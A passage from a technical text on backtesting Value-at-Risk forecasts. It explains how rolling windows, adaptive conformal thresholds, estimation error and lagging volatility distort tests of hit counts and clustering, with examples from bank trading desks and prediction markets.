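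If the forecasts are correct, the probability of at least one hit in 40 separate calendar years is about 18%. If the tester instead starts a new one-year period every trading day and prices follow a random walk, the probability rises to about 75%, according to an approximation like Naus's. On average, 0.5% of the periods still have a hit, but the tester is now looking for the worst year among all possible starting dates.

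Loois found that, for realistic parameter values, using rolling periods can make an extreme event seven times as likely to appear. This error affected an official Dutch review of the fall in share prices that pension funds must be able to withstand. The review concluded that the assumed fall was too small because it found too many historical violations. Loois shows that the rolling window can explain the number of violations. The count was therefore poor evidence against the assumed fall, although the assumed fall may still have been too small.

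### Thresholds taken from past outcomes

Historical simulation takes its threshold from past outcomes, so each new outcome helps to set later thresholds. How the forecaster treats old data determines whether this reuse makes the hits dependent.

Suppose first that the forecaster keeps the full history and that the losses are exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely). If a day counts as a hit when its loss is among the largest 5% of all losses so far, including that day's, then the hits are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls this result "surprising and deep" and credits it to a 2002 paper by Vladimir Vovk.

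An example with three days shows why the ranks are independent. Three different losses can occur in six orders, all equally likely. The second loss ranks first or second among the first two, and the third ranks first, second or third among all three. Each order gives a different pair of ranks, so all six pairs are equally likely and the two ranks are independent. The same argument works for longer records because today's rank depends on which losses came before but not on their order, while the earlier ranks depend only on that order.

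The hits are independent, but their probability is not exactly 5% every day. Only a whole number of the t losses can be in the top 5%, so the probability is 5% rounded down to a multiple of 1/t, which makes a hit impossible before day 20. The result also requires that no two losses are equal.

#### A reference sample that never changes

A forecaster might instead calculate the threshold from the first 250 days and never update it. The same error in the threshold then affects all later hits. For a 5% threshold, the true probability of a hit has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across possible 250-day samples.

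If the losses are independent, the hits are still independent once the threshold is fixed, but their rate differs from the stated one. LRind therefore remains valid, but LRuc and LRcc reject too often. Lis (2026), in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform*, found the corresponding effect for percentiles, which record each outcome's position in the whole reference sample. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that the forecast distribution contains no error. With a single reference sample, its statistic behaves almost exactly as it would in a comparison of two random samples, so the ordinary critical values are too low.

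#### A rolling reference sample

Most forecasters drop old data because markets change. If the losses are exchangeable, ranking each one against the full history would make the misses independent, but dropping old data removes that independence.

Take a forecaster who uses the largest loss of the last 19 days as the 5% threshold. If the losses are exchangeable, today's loss is the largest of the 20 with a probability of exactly 5%, so the average hit rate is correct. Now suppose that there was a hit j days ago, with j no more than 19. That loss is still in the window, and it was larger than every loss in the 19 days before it. To exceed the threshold, today's loss must be the largest of all 20 + j days that the two comparisons cover. The probability of another hit is therefore

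1/(20 + j).

The probability of a hit is 4.8% on the day after a hit, 3.3% after ten days and 2.6% after 19. On the next day, the old loss leaves the window and the probability returns to 5%. A hit therefore makes another less likely for the next 19 days, although nothing in the market has changed.

LRind would hardly detect this, because it compares only 4.8% with 5.0%. The effect on the hit count is much larger. In a long record, the variance of the count is only about 38% of what it would be if hits were independent. A nominal 5% count test over 1,000 days would then reject only about 0.2% of the time, and it would be slower to detect a real fault that raised the hit rate.

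Lis ran 2,000 simulations of percentiles computed from a rolling 252-day window. The percentiles were more evenly spread than independent draws, particularly when the test period was about as long as the window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic then had almost no correlation with the same statistic computed from the exact percentiles, so it was a poor measure of how unusual the outcomes were. The European Central Bank recommends such tests for checking banks' internal risk models.

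Zumbach's suspiciously good tile-test results, described earlier, have the same cause. An unusual number of middling returns also corrects itself, because those returns add values near the centre of the trailing sample and the next returns then get percentiles closer to 0 or 1. In simulations of about 20 years, with a 500-day trailing sample and tiles five years long, the distribution of the test statistic barely overlapped with that for independent percentiles. Zumbach warns that other backtests have the same problem and need the same kind of simulated benchmark.

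A test against that benchmark shows only whether the forecasts are as good as the method could produce in a market with constant volatility, not whether the hits are i.i.d. at the stated rate.

### Thresholds that move after every hit

The ranking method described above belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a model's past errors to build prediction intervals. Its basic guarantee requires exchangeable data. For data that change over time, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. The forecaster starts with a working level α₁ equal to p, uses the α_t quantile of past outcomes as the threshold on day t, and then updates the level:

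α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(p − I_t).

The step size γ is a small positive number. The working level falls by γ(1 − p) after a hit, which makes the next threshold more conservative, and rises by γp after a day without a hit.

Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a close relative that moves the threshold itself. If q_t is the size of loss that counts as a hit, the rule is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(I_t − p),

where η is again a step size. Adding up these changes over T days and rearranging gives

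(number of hits) − pT = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η.

If losses lie between 0 and some maximum B, the threshold stays close to that range. It must fall once it exceeds B, because no hit is possible there, and rise once it is below 0, because a hit is certain. The right-hand side of the equation therefore stays bounded while T grows, so the hit rate approaches p, differing from it by at most (B + η)/(ηT). This holds for any sequence of losses, including one chosen by an adversary.

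The guarantee does not require independent hits, and the rule itself tends to make them dependent. Suppose that returns are independent with a standard normal distribution, the coverage rate is 5% and η is 0.5. A hit raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.12, which cuts the probability of a hit the next day from 5% to 1.7%. Each day without a hit then lowers the threshold by 0.025, so it takes 19 such days to return to 1.645. As a result, the hits are more evenly spaced than independent hits would be.

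The same equation can also make hits cluster. If volatility doubles, the correct threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.29. With a smaller step of 0.05, the threshold can reach that level only after about 33 more hits than the stated rate implies. When volatility later halves, an equal shortage of hits brings the threshold back down, and the overall hit rate is again correct.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that, even for i.i.d. data, a constant step size brings the probability of a hit arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. The forecaster alternates between intervals that include everything and intervals that include nothing. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the underlying model converges, the probability of a hit converges to p. But a forecaster with very small steps can't follow a sudden change.

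A count test is nearly useless for such forecasts. With η at 0.5 and returns in percent, if the threshold ends the record within one percentage point of where it started, the hit count must be within two of the expected number. If hits were independent, the standard deviation of the count over 1,000 days would be about seven. Passing the test shows that the update rule worked as designed, but gives little information about whether the threshold was right on any particular day. Tests of dependence are more useful. A 2025 paper by Retzlaff and colleagues applies VaR backtests to conformal forecasts.

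#### Testing the average rate when hits are dependent

Conformal methods usually guarantee only average coverage, so clustered hits do not by themselves violate the guarantee. But clustering makes the observed hit rate more variable, and a tester checking only the average has to allow for this.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, worked out the required correction for a forecaster who sets a cutoff once, from n past errors, and uses it for the next m outcomes. If the dependence fades quickly enough, the observed coverage is approximately normal in long records, with standard error

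σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

The term 1/n comes from error in the cutoff, and 1/m comes from chance variation in the test period. If the errors are independent, σ² is p(1 − p). If the errors are dependent, σ² also includes the covariances between hits at every time lag. The tester can estimate σ² by dividing the calibration period into blocks and measuring how much the hit rate varies between them.

In simulations with two models of changing volatility, the true standard deviation was 1.4 and 2.0 times the value for independent errors. Nominal 5% tests that ignored the dependence rejected the correct average rate in 16% and 32% of the samples. Correcting the tests with the estimated standard error lowered these figures to 5.5% and 5.6%. These results are for about half a million observations in each period. With 512 in each, the corrected test rejected the correct rate in 10.5% and 12.9% of the samples,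 and using critical values from Student's t distribution lowered this to 4.8% and 6.2%.

The problem is worse when the dependence is very persistent. Zhai and colleagues also simulated errors with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. For 90% intervals, the middle 95% of observed coverage rates ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%, even with a million observations for calibration and a million for testing. The limiting distribution is no longer normal, so the researchers estimate it by repeating the calibration and the test on shorter stretches of the calibration data.

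They applied this method to hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, where 90% intervals covered about 91.2% of the outcomes. A test that assumes exchangeable data rejected the 90% rate, but theirs did not. Forecasts with errors this persistent may still fail conditional coverage badly. The theory assumes a fixed cutoff and stationary data, so it does not extend to adaptive methods that move the cutoff after each hit.

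### Errors in estimated parameters

Many VaR models are formulas with a few parameters that the bank estimates from past returns. Even if the formula is right, errors in these estimates lead to errors in the thresholds. *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk* (Escanciano and Olmo, 2007; journal version 2010) showed that the usual tests can then have the wrong critical values, and derived a correction for three ways of estimating the parameters. A fixed scheme estimates them once, a rolling scheme uses the most recent R days, and an expanding scheme uses all the data so far.

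For the count test, the variance of a hit, p(1 − p), gives way to

p(1 − p) + 2λ₁Aρ + λ₂AVA′.

Here A measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the probability of a hit, and V is the sampling variance of the estimates. ρ is the covariance between a day's hit and the effect of that day's return on the estimates. The two weights depend on the scheme and on r, the number of test days divided by the number of estimation days.

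| Scheme | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | r |
| Rolling, r up to 1 | r/2 | r − r²/3 |
| Rolling, r above 1 | 1 − 1/(2r) | 1 − 1/(3r) |
| Expanding | 1 − ln(1 + r)/r | 2 × [1 − ln(1 + r)/r] |

If the estimation period is much longer than the test period, r and the correction are both close to zero. With a fixed scheme, the correction can only raise the variance, so the uncorrected test rejects too often. With the other two schemes, the correction can raise or lower the variance, because ρ may be negative.

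The formula simplifies when returns are i.i.d. and the only parameter is the threshold, estimated by the quantile of past returns. If f is the density of returns at the threshold, A is f, V is p(1 − p)/f² and ρ is −p(1 − p)/f. The variance is then p(1 − p) × (1 − 2λ₁ + λ₂). The next table gives the last factor for 500 estimation days, with the rejection rate of an uncorrected 5% count test in parentheses.

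| Scheme | 500 test days | 1,000 test days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.00 (17%) | 3.00 (26%) |
| Rolling | 0.67 (1.6%) | 0.33 (0.1%) |
| Expanding | 1.00 (5%) | 1.00 (5%) |

The expanding scheme needs no correction, which is consistent with hits being independent when they are ranked against their full history. The rolling scheme makes the count too regular, as in the 19-day example. These large-sample figures overstate the effect when few past returns lie beyond the threshold. For the 19-day window, the formula gives a factor of about 0.01 over 1,000 days, while the actual factor is 0.38.

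Models with changing volatility have more parameters, and there is no such simple answer for them. Barendse and colleagues simulated these models and tested forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall. Tests that ignored estimation error rejected correct models up to 36% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The results were worst when the test period was long relative to the estimation period. The corrected tests rejected correct models at most 15% of the time, but they also detected faulty models less often, by at most 10 to 15 percentage points.

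The correction also often changed the test results on real data, raising p-values for forecasts of the FTSE 100 share index from below 5% or 10% to well above those levels. The change was largest for two GARCH models tested from 2009 to 2019. The p-values rose less during the financial crisis, so the evidence against the models was stronger in that period.

#### Whether a test should excuse estimation error

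Dimitriadis and Hoga deliberately leave this allowance out of their monitoring scheme. They treat a forecast as a finished product, so they judge the choice of model and the method of estimation together. They follow an established approach to comparing forecasts, and Hoga and Demetrescu defended the same choice for monitoring VaR.

The disagreement is mainly about which null hypothesis to test. Escanciano and Olmo ask whether the model would be right with the best possible parameters, while Dimitriadis and Hoga ask whether the thresholds the bank actually issued were right. If a bank has an excellent model but estimates it from too few days of data, the corrected test may pass the model even though the bank's capital depended on inaccurate thresholds.

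The second question is usually the relevant one for a supervisor, who often sees only thresholds and outcomes, while the correction requires the model's formula, its derivatives and the estimation method. The correction is more useful to the bank's analysts, because it helps them decide whether to replace the model or estimate it from more data.

An ordinary test can be a poor one even when forecasts are treated as finished products. A threshold from a rolling window contains some error every day, yet in the table a forecaster who uses one passes the count test more easily than a forecaster who knows the true quantile. Engle and Manganelli's regression, which includes the threshold, is better suited to finding this error.

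## What a rejection says about clustered misses

Once a tester has ruled out overlapping forecast periods and other effects of how the forecasts are made, clustered misses usually occur because the threshold reacts too slowly to changes in volatility. The tests do not identify this cause, though, and the same slow threshold can fail one test and pass another.

### Thresholds that lag behind volatility

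Suppose returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that the 5% threshold is −1.645. If volatility doubles but the threshold stays fixed, the threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a hit rises to 20.5%. If volatility halves, the probability falls to about 0.05%. A 1% threshold is more sensitive. When volatility doubles, its hit probability rises to 12.2%, about twelve times the stated rate.

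The misses also get larger when volatility doubles. At the 5% threshold, their average distance past the threshold grows from 0.42 to 1.13. The hit sequence does not include these distances, so a rejection for clustering does not show how much money the clustered misses cost.

Historical simulation does move its threshold, but slowly. The next table shows results for a forecaster who uses the last 250 returns, once volatility has doubled after a long calm period. The table leaves out the random error in the threshold.

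| Turbulent days in the window | 0 | 25 | 50 | 125 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit probability, 5% forecast | 20.5% | 18.3% | 15.9% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit probability, 1% forecast | 12.2% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The typical cluster this lag produces is a bad half-year with scattered hits, rather than the long runs of consecutive hits that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns of. Even when the probability of a hit is 20%, four out of five hits are followed by a day without one.

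If volatility falls back to its old level after 250 days, the window is full of turbulent returns and the 5% threshold is far too cautious. The hit probability starts at 0.05% and is still only about 0.5% after 125 calm days. The forecaster can expect about 27 hits in the turbulent year and three in the calm one, whereas correct forecasts would produce 12.5 in each on average.

This makes 30 hits over the two years against an expected 25, so LRuc is only 1.0. About four of the hits will come the day after another, so LRind is about 2.3, with a p-value of 0.13. The forecasts pass both tests. Yet if 30 hits fell at random over the two years, the probability of 27 or more landing in the first year would be less than five in a million. A 100-day running count would reveal the fault, because the first 100 turbulent days contain about 16 hits.

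Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024) show in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* how large the effect can be in real data. They estimated the 1% threshold for daily S&P 500 losses from eight years of returns and used it for the following year. The threshold from 2000–2007 had 27 hits in 2008, when about 2.5 were expected. They then updated the threshold every day and compared it with one that also used a GARCH model to adjust for current volatility. The largest number of hits in any 250 days was 29 without the adjustment and 10 with it.

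Their results also suggest that changing volatility is enough to explain the clustering. They measured the clustering of the largest losses with the extremal index, which is roughly one divided by the average number of extreme losses in a cluster. The index was 0.20 for the S&P 500 from 1961 to 2022, or about five losses per cluster. Returns simulated from the fitted GARCH model had an average index of 0.21. Once they divided the real returns by their estimated volatility, they could no longer reject an index of 1, the value for independent losses. Keeping only one weekday's returns raised the index only to between 0.29 and 0.50, because turbulent periods last much longer than a week.

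Kiriliouk and Zhou consider clustered hits acceptable in some forecasts. A regulator who wants a stable capital buffer may prefer a threshold that ignores current volatility, and should then check only its long-run coverage. This is a fair argument for a long-run threshold, but a bank that reports the same number as tomorrow's 1% VaR is claiming that, given current conditions, tomorrow's loss has a 1% chance of exceeding it. Clustered hits show that this chance is not 1% every day.

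### Dependence or a changing hit probability

Misses can cluster for two reasons. One miss may make another more likely, for instance if a large loss forces other investors to sell. Or the probability of a miss may change over time without one miss influencing the next.

Let p_t be the probability of a hit on day t, and suppose that the whole path of p_t is fixed in advance. The probability of a sequence of hits is then still a product with one factor per day. The hits are independent, but they are not identically distributed, and they bunch together wherever p_t is high. If the path is itself random, as volatility usually is, and hits have no influence on it, the hits become dependent:

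Cov(I_t, I_{t+k}) = Cov(p_t, p_{t+k}).

A single record contains only one of the paths history could have taken, so we cannot tell from it whether a cluster of misses came from dependence between them or from a changing miss probability. Both violate conditional coverage if the forecaster could have foreseen the change, so the distinction matters less for judging the forecaster than for choosing a test.

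Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, argue that the usual tests concentrate on dependence and neglect changing probabilities. (The null hypothesis of i.i.d. hits already excludes both, so their contribution is the test, not the null.) If the m hits in a record of n days fall on days t₁ to t_m, their statistic is

t₁² + (t₂ − t₁)² + … + (t_m − t_{m−1})² + (n − t_m)².

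The test statistic is the sum of squared durations from earlier comparisons of power. Its critical value comes from simulated records with the same number of hits, so the test assesses only the timing of the hits, not their rate.

In the earlier example of ten hits within 37 days in the middle of a 1,000-day record, the sum is about 465,000, compared with an average of about 166,000 for ten hits placed at random. Almost all of it comes from the two quiet spells before and after the burst, and the nine short gaps inside the burst add only 144. The test therefore detects a cluster through the long quiet spells in the rest of the record.

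Ziggel and colleagues simulated a model that fails to adjust when the market moves from calm to turbulent periods. They divided each record into quarters with different hit probabilities whose average was correct. The table gives the percentage of 1,000-day records in which each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Stated rate | Hit probability in the four quarters | Markov | Weibull | Squared durations |
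|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2%, 6.5%, 3.5%, 8% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 45.6 |
| 5% | 0%, 7.5%, 2.5%, 10% | 12.4 | 79.4 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.4%, 1.3%, 0.7%, 1.6% | 6.4 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 0%, 1.5%, 0.5%, 2% | 8.7 | 5.1 | 22.5 |

In the first row, the Markov test does hardly better than chance because the changing probability adds too few pairs of hits on adjacent days to detect reliably. With those four probabilities, a record should contain about 3.1 such pairs, compared with 2.5 if the probability were always 5%. The number of hits changes far more, from about 5 in the first quarter of the record to 20 in the last.

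A tester could use this difference directly by splitting the record at the date when the market changed and running a count test on each part. Ziggel and colleagues object that a count test has little power on short parts and that the tester rarely knows where to split.

### Reading the results together

Running several tests gives more information than any one of them, provided the tester reads the results as a set.

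| Tests that reject | What usually lies behind it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| LRuc only | The threshold is too close to zero, or too far from it, most of the time | Whether there are too many or too few hits, and whether the model's other quantiles are wrong in the same direction |
| LRind only | The average is right but the threshold reacts at the wrong times | Whether π̂11 is above π̂01, and how many adjacent pairs the result depends on |
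| LRuc and LRind | The threshold has both faults, or one bad episode caused both rejections | The dates of the hits, and the results without that episode |
| Only the running-window test | The hit rate changed for weeks or months | When the cluster began and ended, and whether other series had hits then |

When LRind rejects, the first step is to compare π̂11 with π̂01, which helps distinguish a threshold that reacts too slowly from one that overreacts to every large loss. These two faults need opposite corrections.

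To date a cluster, the tester can use a cumulative sum. Wied, Weiß and Ziggel (2015), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Forecasts*, compare the number of hits in the first j days, H_j, with the share of all hits that those days should contain. For a record of n days the statistic is

C = max over j of |H_j − (j/n) × H_n| / (s√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the daily hits. The 5% critical value is 1.358 in long records, and the day j with the largest difference is an estimate of when the hit rate changed. For the two-year example with 27 hits and then three, C is about 2.3. The maximum comes around day 205, some weeks before volatility actually falls, because by then the threshold has nearly caught up and the hit rate has dropped below its two-year average. The estimated date is when the forecasts changed from bad to good, which need not be when the market changed.

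Once the tester knows when the misses clustered, other series can help explain why. If forecasts for unrelated portfolios failed in the same weeks, the market probably became turbulent and all the models were slow to adjust. If only one portfolio has the cluster, its model, data or positions are more likely to be the cause.

The most direct check is to add a volatility model to the forecasts and test them again. *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a reason to do this even for methods that seem to have no model. It shows that plain historical simulation is a special case of a general method that rescales past returns by volatility, so anyone who uses it implicitly assumes something about how volatility behaves. The paper recommends extracting the shocks implied by this assumption and testing them for dependence over time and for changing variance.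 These tests use every day's return, not just the few days with hits.

If the misses stop clustering after the refit, slow adjustment to volatility is a good explanation. The retest should use returns that played no part in choosing the new model, because a tester who tries several models on the same returns and keeps the one that passes has selected it partly by luck.

### Different methods on the same returns

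Financial Risk Forecasting's *Test Backtesting* shows these patterns in practice by comparing four methods of forecasting the 1% VaR for the S&P 500 over 6,938 days, from November 1997 to June 2025. In the table, EWMA is an average of past squared returns that gives recent days more weight. The last column follows from the hit counts and the LRind values, and the number in parentheses is what to expect if the same hits were independent.

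| Method | Hits (69 expected) | LRuc | LRind | Pairs of hits on adjacent days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 107 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 8 (1.7) |
| EWMA | 151 | 72.6 | 9.5 | 10 (3.3) |
| GARCH | 136 | 50.5 | 1.7 | 5 (2.7) |
| GARCH with fat tails | 87 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4 (1.1) |

All four models fail the count test at the 5% level, and only the ordinary GARCH model passes the independence test. Both GARCH models estimate volatility in much the same way, but the one with fat tails sets its threshold further out, which removed 49 hits but only one adjacent pair. Fewer pairs are expected at the lower hit rate, so the remaining hits look more clustered. With one pair fewer, LRind would be 2.3 and the fat-tailed model would pass. The test results therefore don't show that the ordinary GARCH model has the best timing or that fat tails make the timing worse.

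The evidence is firmer for historical simulation, because eight pairs are hard to attribute to chance when fewer than two were expected. The chapter's plot of the hits also shows a cluster in early 2020 for every method, including the GARCH model that passed. LRind is computed over all 27 years, so a few weeks of clustered hits may not be enough to reject independence.

In *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance*, Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of forecasting the 5% VaR of the same index over 1,257 days from 2020 to 2024. A dynamic linear model, which updates its estimates gradually as data arrive, had 75 hits, compared with an expected 63. Its LRuc was 2.3 and its LRind 4.1, so only the independence test rejected it. A GARCH model with fat tails had 130 hits, an LRuc of 58.5 and an LRind of 1.8, so only the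 count test rejected it. A neural network had 68 hits and passed both tests.

A badly wrong hit rate can hide clustering, as the counts of adjacent pairs of misses show. The dynamic linear model had nine pairs where 4.5 were expected, and the GARCH model had 18 where 13.5 were expected. Both had an excess of 4.5 pairs, but the same excess is weaker evidence of clustering when the expected number is larger, so the GARCH model passed.

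The neural network's clean result is not strong evidence of good timing either. The network forecasts the average return and adds errors drawn from its past forecasts, which gives it no obvious way to widen the range when volatility jumps. The study's figures also call for caution. The table gives the dynamic linear model a hit rate of 6.0% with clustering, but another passage gives it 4.8% without clustering. And a hit rate of 10.3% is so high for a GARCH model with fat tails that a mistake in setting up the forecasts is at least as likely as a fault in the model.

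The clearest example of LRind rejecting a model when LRuc does not comes from Alswaidan and colleagues. They also tested 1% thresholds from models that ignore the current level of volatility. In the held-out data, the GARCH version had six hits, almost exactly the expected number, with an LRuc of 0.01. Its LRind was 20.9, which means that three of the six hits came the day after another hit. Every model in this comparison failed the independence test, with LRind values from 4.7 to 56.5. Alswaidan and colleagues reasonably attribute these failures to the market's changing volatility, since such different models are unlikely to share any other fault.

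### Trading desks and banks

A real bank's record may contain very few hits. The four trading desks studied by Berkowitz and colleagues had between one and nine each, at a bank that used historical simulation for its 1% VaR. The last four columns are simulated p-values.

| Desk | Days | Hits (expected) | Count test | Markov (joint) | Ljung–Box, 5 lags | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 (9) | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.551 | 0.376 |
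| 2 | 811 | 5 (8) | 0.259 | 0.320 | 0.838 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 623 | 1 (6) | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.992 | – |
| 4 | 623 | 4 (6) | 0.330 | 0.369 | 0.009 | 0.060 |

The joint test rejects desk 3's forecasts because the desk had too few hits, which means the bank overstated the desk's risk. This shortage accounts for nearly all of the joint statistic, since LRuc is 6.846 and LRcc is 6.849. There was only one hit, so clustering was impossible. At the other desks, LRind is below 0.2 because no desk had hits on adjacent days.

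Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that clustering was severe enough to reject the VaR models of two desks, but the evidence is thin. Desk 4's rejection depends on one pair of hits a few days apart. Desk 2's rejection comes only from the regression that includes the other desks' VaR forecasts, so it may have nothing to do with the timing of desk 2's own hits.

Another check in the same study is more informative because it uses all the days. Berkowitz and colleagues regressed the size of each day's profit or loss on that day's VaR. If the VaR follows volatility, it should be higher on days with large gains or losses. The desks' VaR explained 3.6%, 6.9%, 1.5% and 1.9% of the variation at desks 1 to 4. In data simulated from GARCH models of the desks, the true VaR explained 8.1%, 14.2%, 0.8% and 12.1%. The VaR at desks 1, 2 and 4 therefore followed volatility poorly, even though hardly any test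 of their hits could show it.

Besides slow adjustment to the market, changes in the desk's positions could also have caused the clustered misses. A bank's historical simulation applies past price changes to today's positions, so the VaR can jump when a desk buys something that was recently volatile. Desk 2's VaR sometimes shifted to a new level while its profits and losses did not. Hit tests cannot distinguish a poor volatility estimate from a wrong tail shape or a problem with the positions, so after a rejection somebody has to examine the model itself.

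With even fewer hits, passing an independence test means nothing at all. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) applied Christoffersen's independence test to forecasts of the ten-day 1% VaR for the S&P 500. Over 7,286 trading days, historical simulation had three hits, in October 1997, August 1998 and September 2008. A correct forecast would have had about 73. Three isolated hits give an LRind of about 0.002 however they fall, so these forecasts could not have failed. (All three dates were one-day crashes, so the study may have compared daily losses with a ten-day threshold, which would explain why there were so few hits.)

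#### Hits on the same day

When a bank has several desks, hits can cluster across desks as well as over time. Wied and colleagues take clusters over time to indicate a faulty model. They take hits at several desks on the same day to indicate that the desks' losses do not offset each other, which the bank needs to know, though each desk's forecast may still be correct. The null hypothesis of Wied and colleagues' test therefore allows same-day hits to depend on one another, and requires only that one day's hits do not help predict a later day's at any desk. Their cumulative sum also works for several desks, with the total number of hits each day in place of a single 0 or 1.

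The same distinction helps with public data on banks. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, counts exceptions at the roughly three dozen banks that report them to US regulators. The quarterly count never exceeded seven from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, then ranged from 10 to 30 from the end of 2021 to early 2023. It then fell, and rose again to 15 in the last quarter of 2024.

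The low counts in the article are more unusual than the high ones, which it treats as a sign that the models were struggling. Together, 34 banks with correct 1% forecasts would have about 21 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The 30 in the second quarter of 2022 are somewhat above that, while the seven or fewer in the quiet quarters are far below it. A likely reason for the low counts is that the crash of March 2020 was still in the banks' data windows and kept their thresholds too cautious, as in the calm year of the earlier example. Swings between too few exceptions and roughly enough are a form of clustering that a limit on the number of exceptions will never detect.

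The number of banks that had exceptions is a clue to the cause. In the last quarter of 2024, 12 of 34 banks had at least one of the 15 exceptions, about as many as expected if the exceptions fell at random among the banks. That looks like a shock to the whole market. The 30 exceptions of 2022 occurred at only 14 banks, compared with about 20 expected by chance. In one quarter of 2023, four banks had all ten exceptions, compared with about nine banks expected by chance, so those four probably had problems of their own. The quarterly totals do not include the dates needed to test whether the exceptions at any one bank were independent.

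The counts also don't show how serious the misses were. The article names Huntington Bancshares among the banks that exceeded their VaR repeatedly, but its average VaR was only $586,000. A miss of the same proportion at JPMorgan Chase would matter far more to the financial system.

### Hourly price ranges in prediction markets

Clustered misses also occur outside banking. Xi and colleagues forecast hourly 95% price ranges for contracts on Kalshi. Their forecasts showed both a false sign of clustering and real clustering that a volatility model mostly removed.

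The false sign came from ordinary GARCH forecasts. In the pooled data, the probability of a hit was 0.7% after an hour without one and 7.4% after an hour with one. This tenfold difference is the effect of pooling described earlier. To remove it, Xi and colleagues compared each contract only with itself. If a contract has K hits in N hours and L pairs of consecutive hours, random placement gives an average of

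L × K(K − 1) / (N(N − 1))

adjacent pairs of hits. A contract with five hits in 100 consecutive hours should have 0.2. Adding up the differences between the actual and expected pairs over all contracts, and dividing by the total number of consecutive hours, gives a measure of clustering that does not depend on how hit rates differ between contracts. For the GARCH forecasts it was close to zero. Even that is only weak evidence of good timing, because their ranges were so wide that they contained the price in 99% of hours.

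The real clustering appeared in forecasts that set the width of the range from the contract's price, the time left until its outcome, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the trading volume. These forecasts don't use recent price changes. They had 4.2 more adjacent pairs of hits per 1,000 transitions than random placement would give. This is a large excess, because independence would produce a total of about 2.5 pairs per 1,000 transitions if every contract had hits in 5% of hours.

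Xi and colleagues then let the ranges widen after unexpectedly large price changes. When the width reacted only to the last hour's change, it overreacted, and there were 4.0 too few pairs per 1,000 transitions. With a GARCH adjustment, which also takes earlier changes into account, the shortage was only 0.8, and the ranges contained the price in 95.5% of hours. The remaining difference is still statistically significant because the data cover millions of hours, but its sign has changed. Hits now follow each other slightly less often than they would if they were independent, so making the ranges react even more strongly to the latest price change would probably make the forecasts worse.
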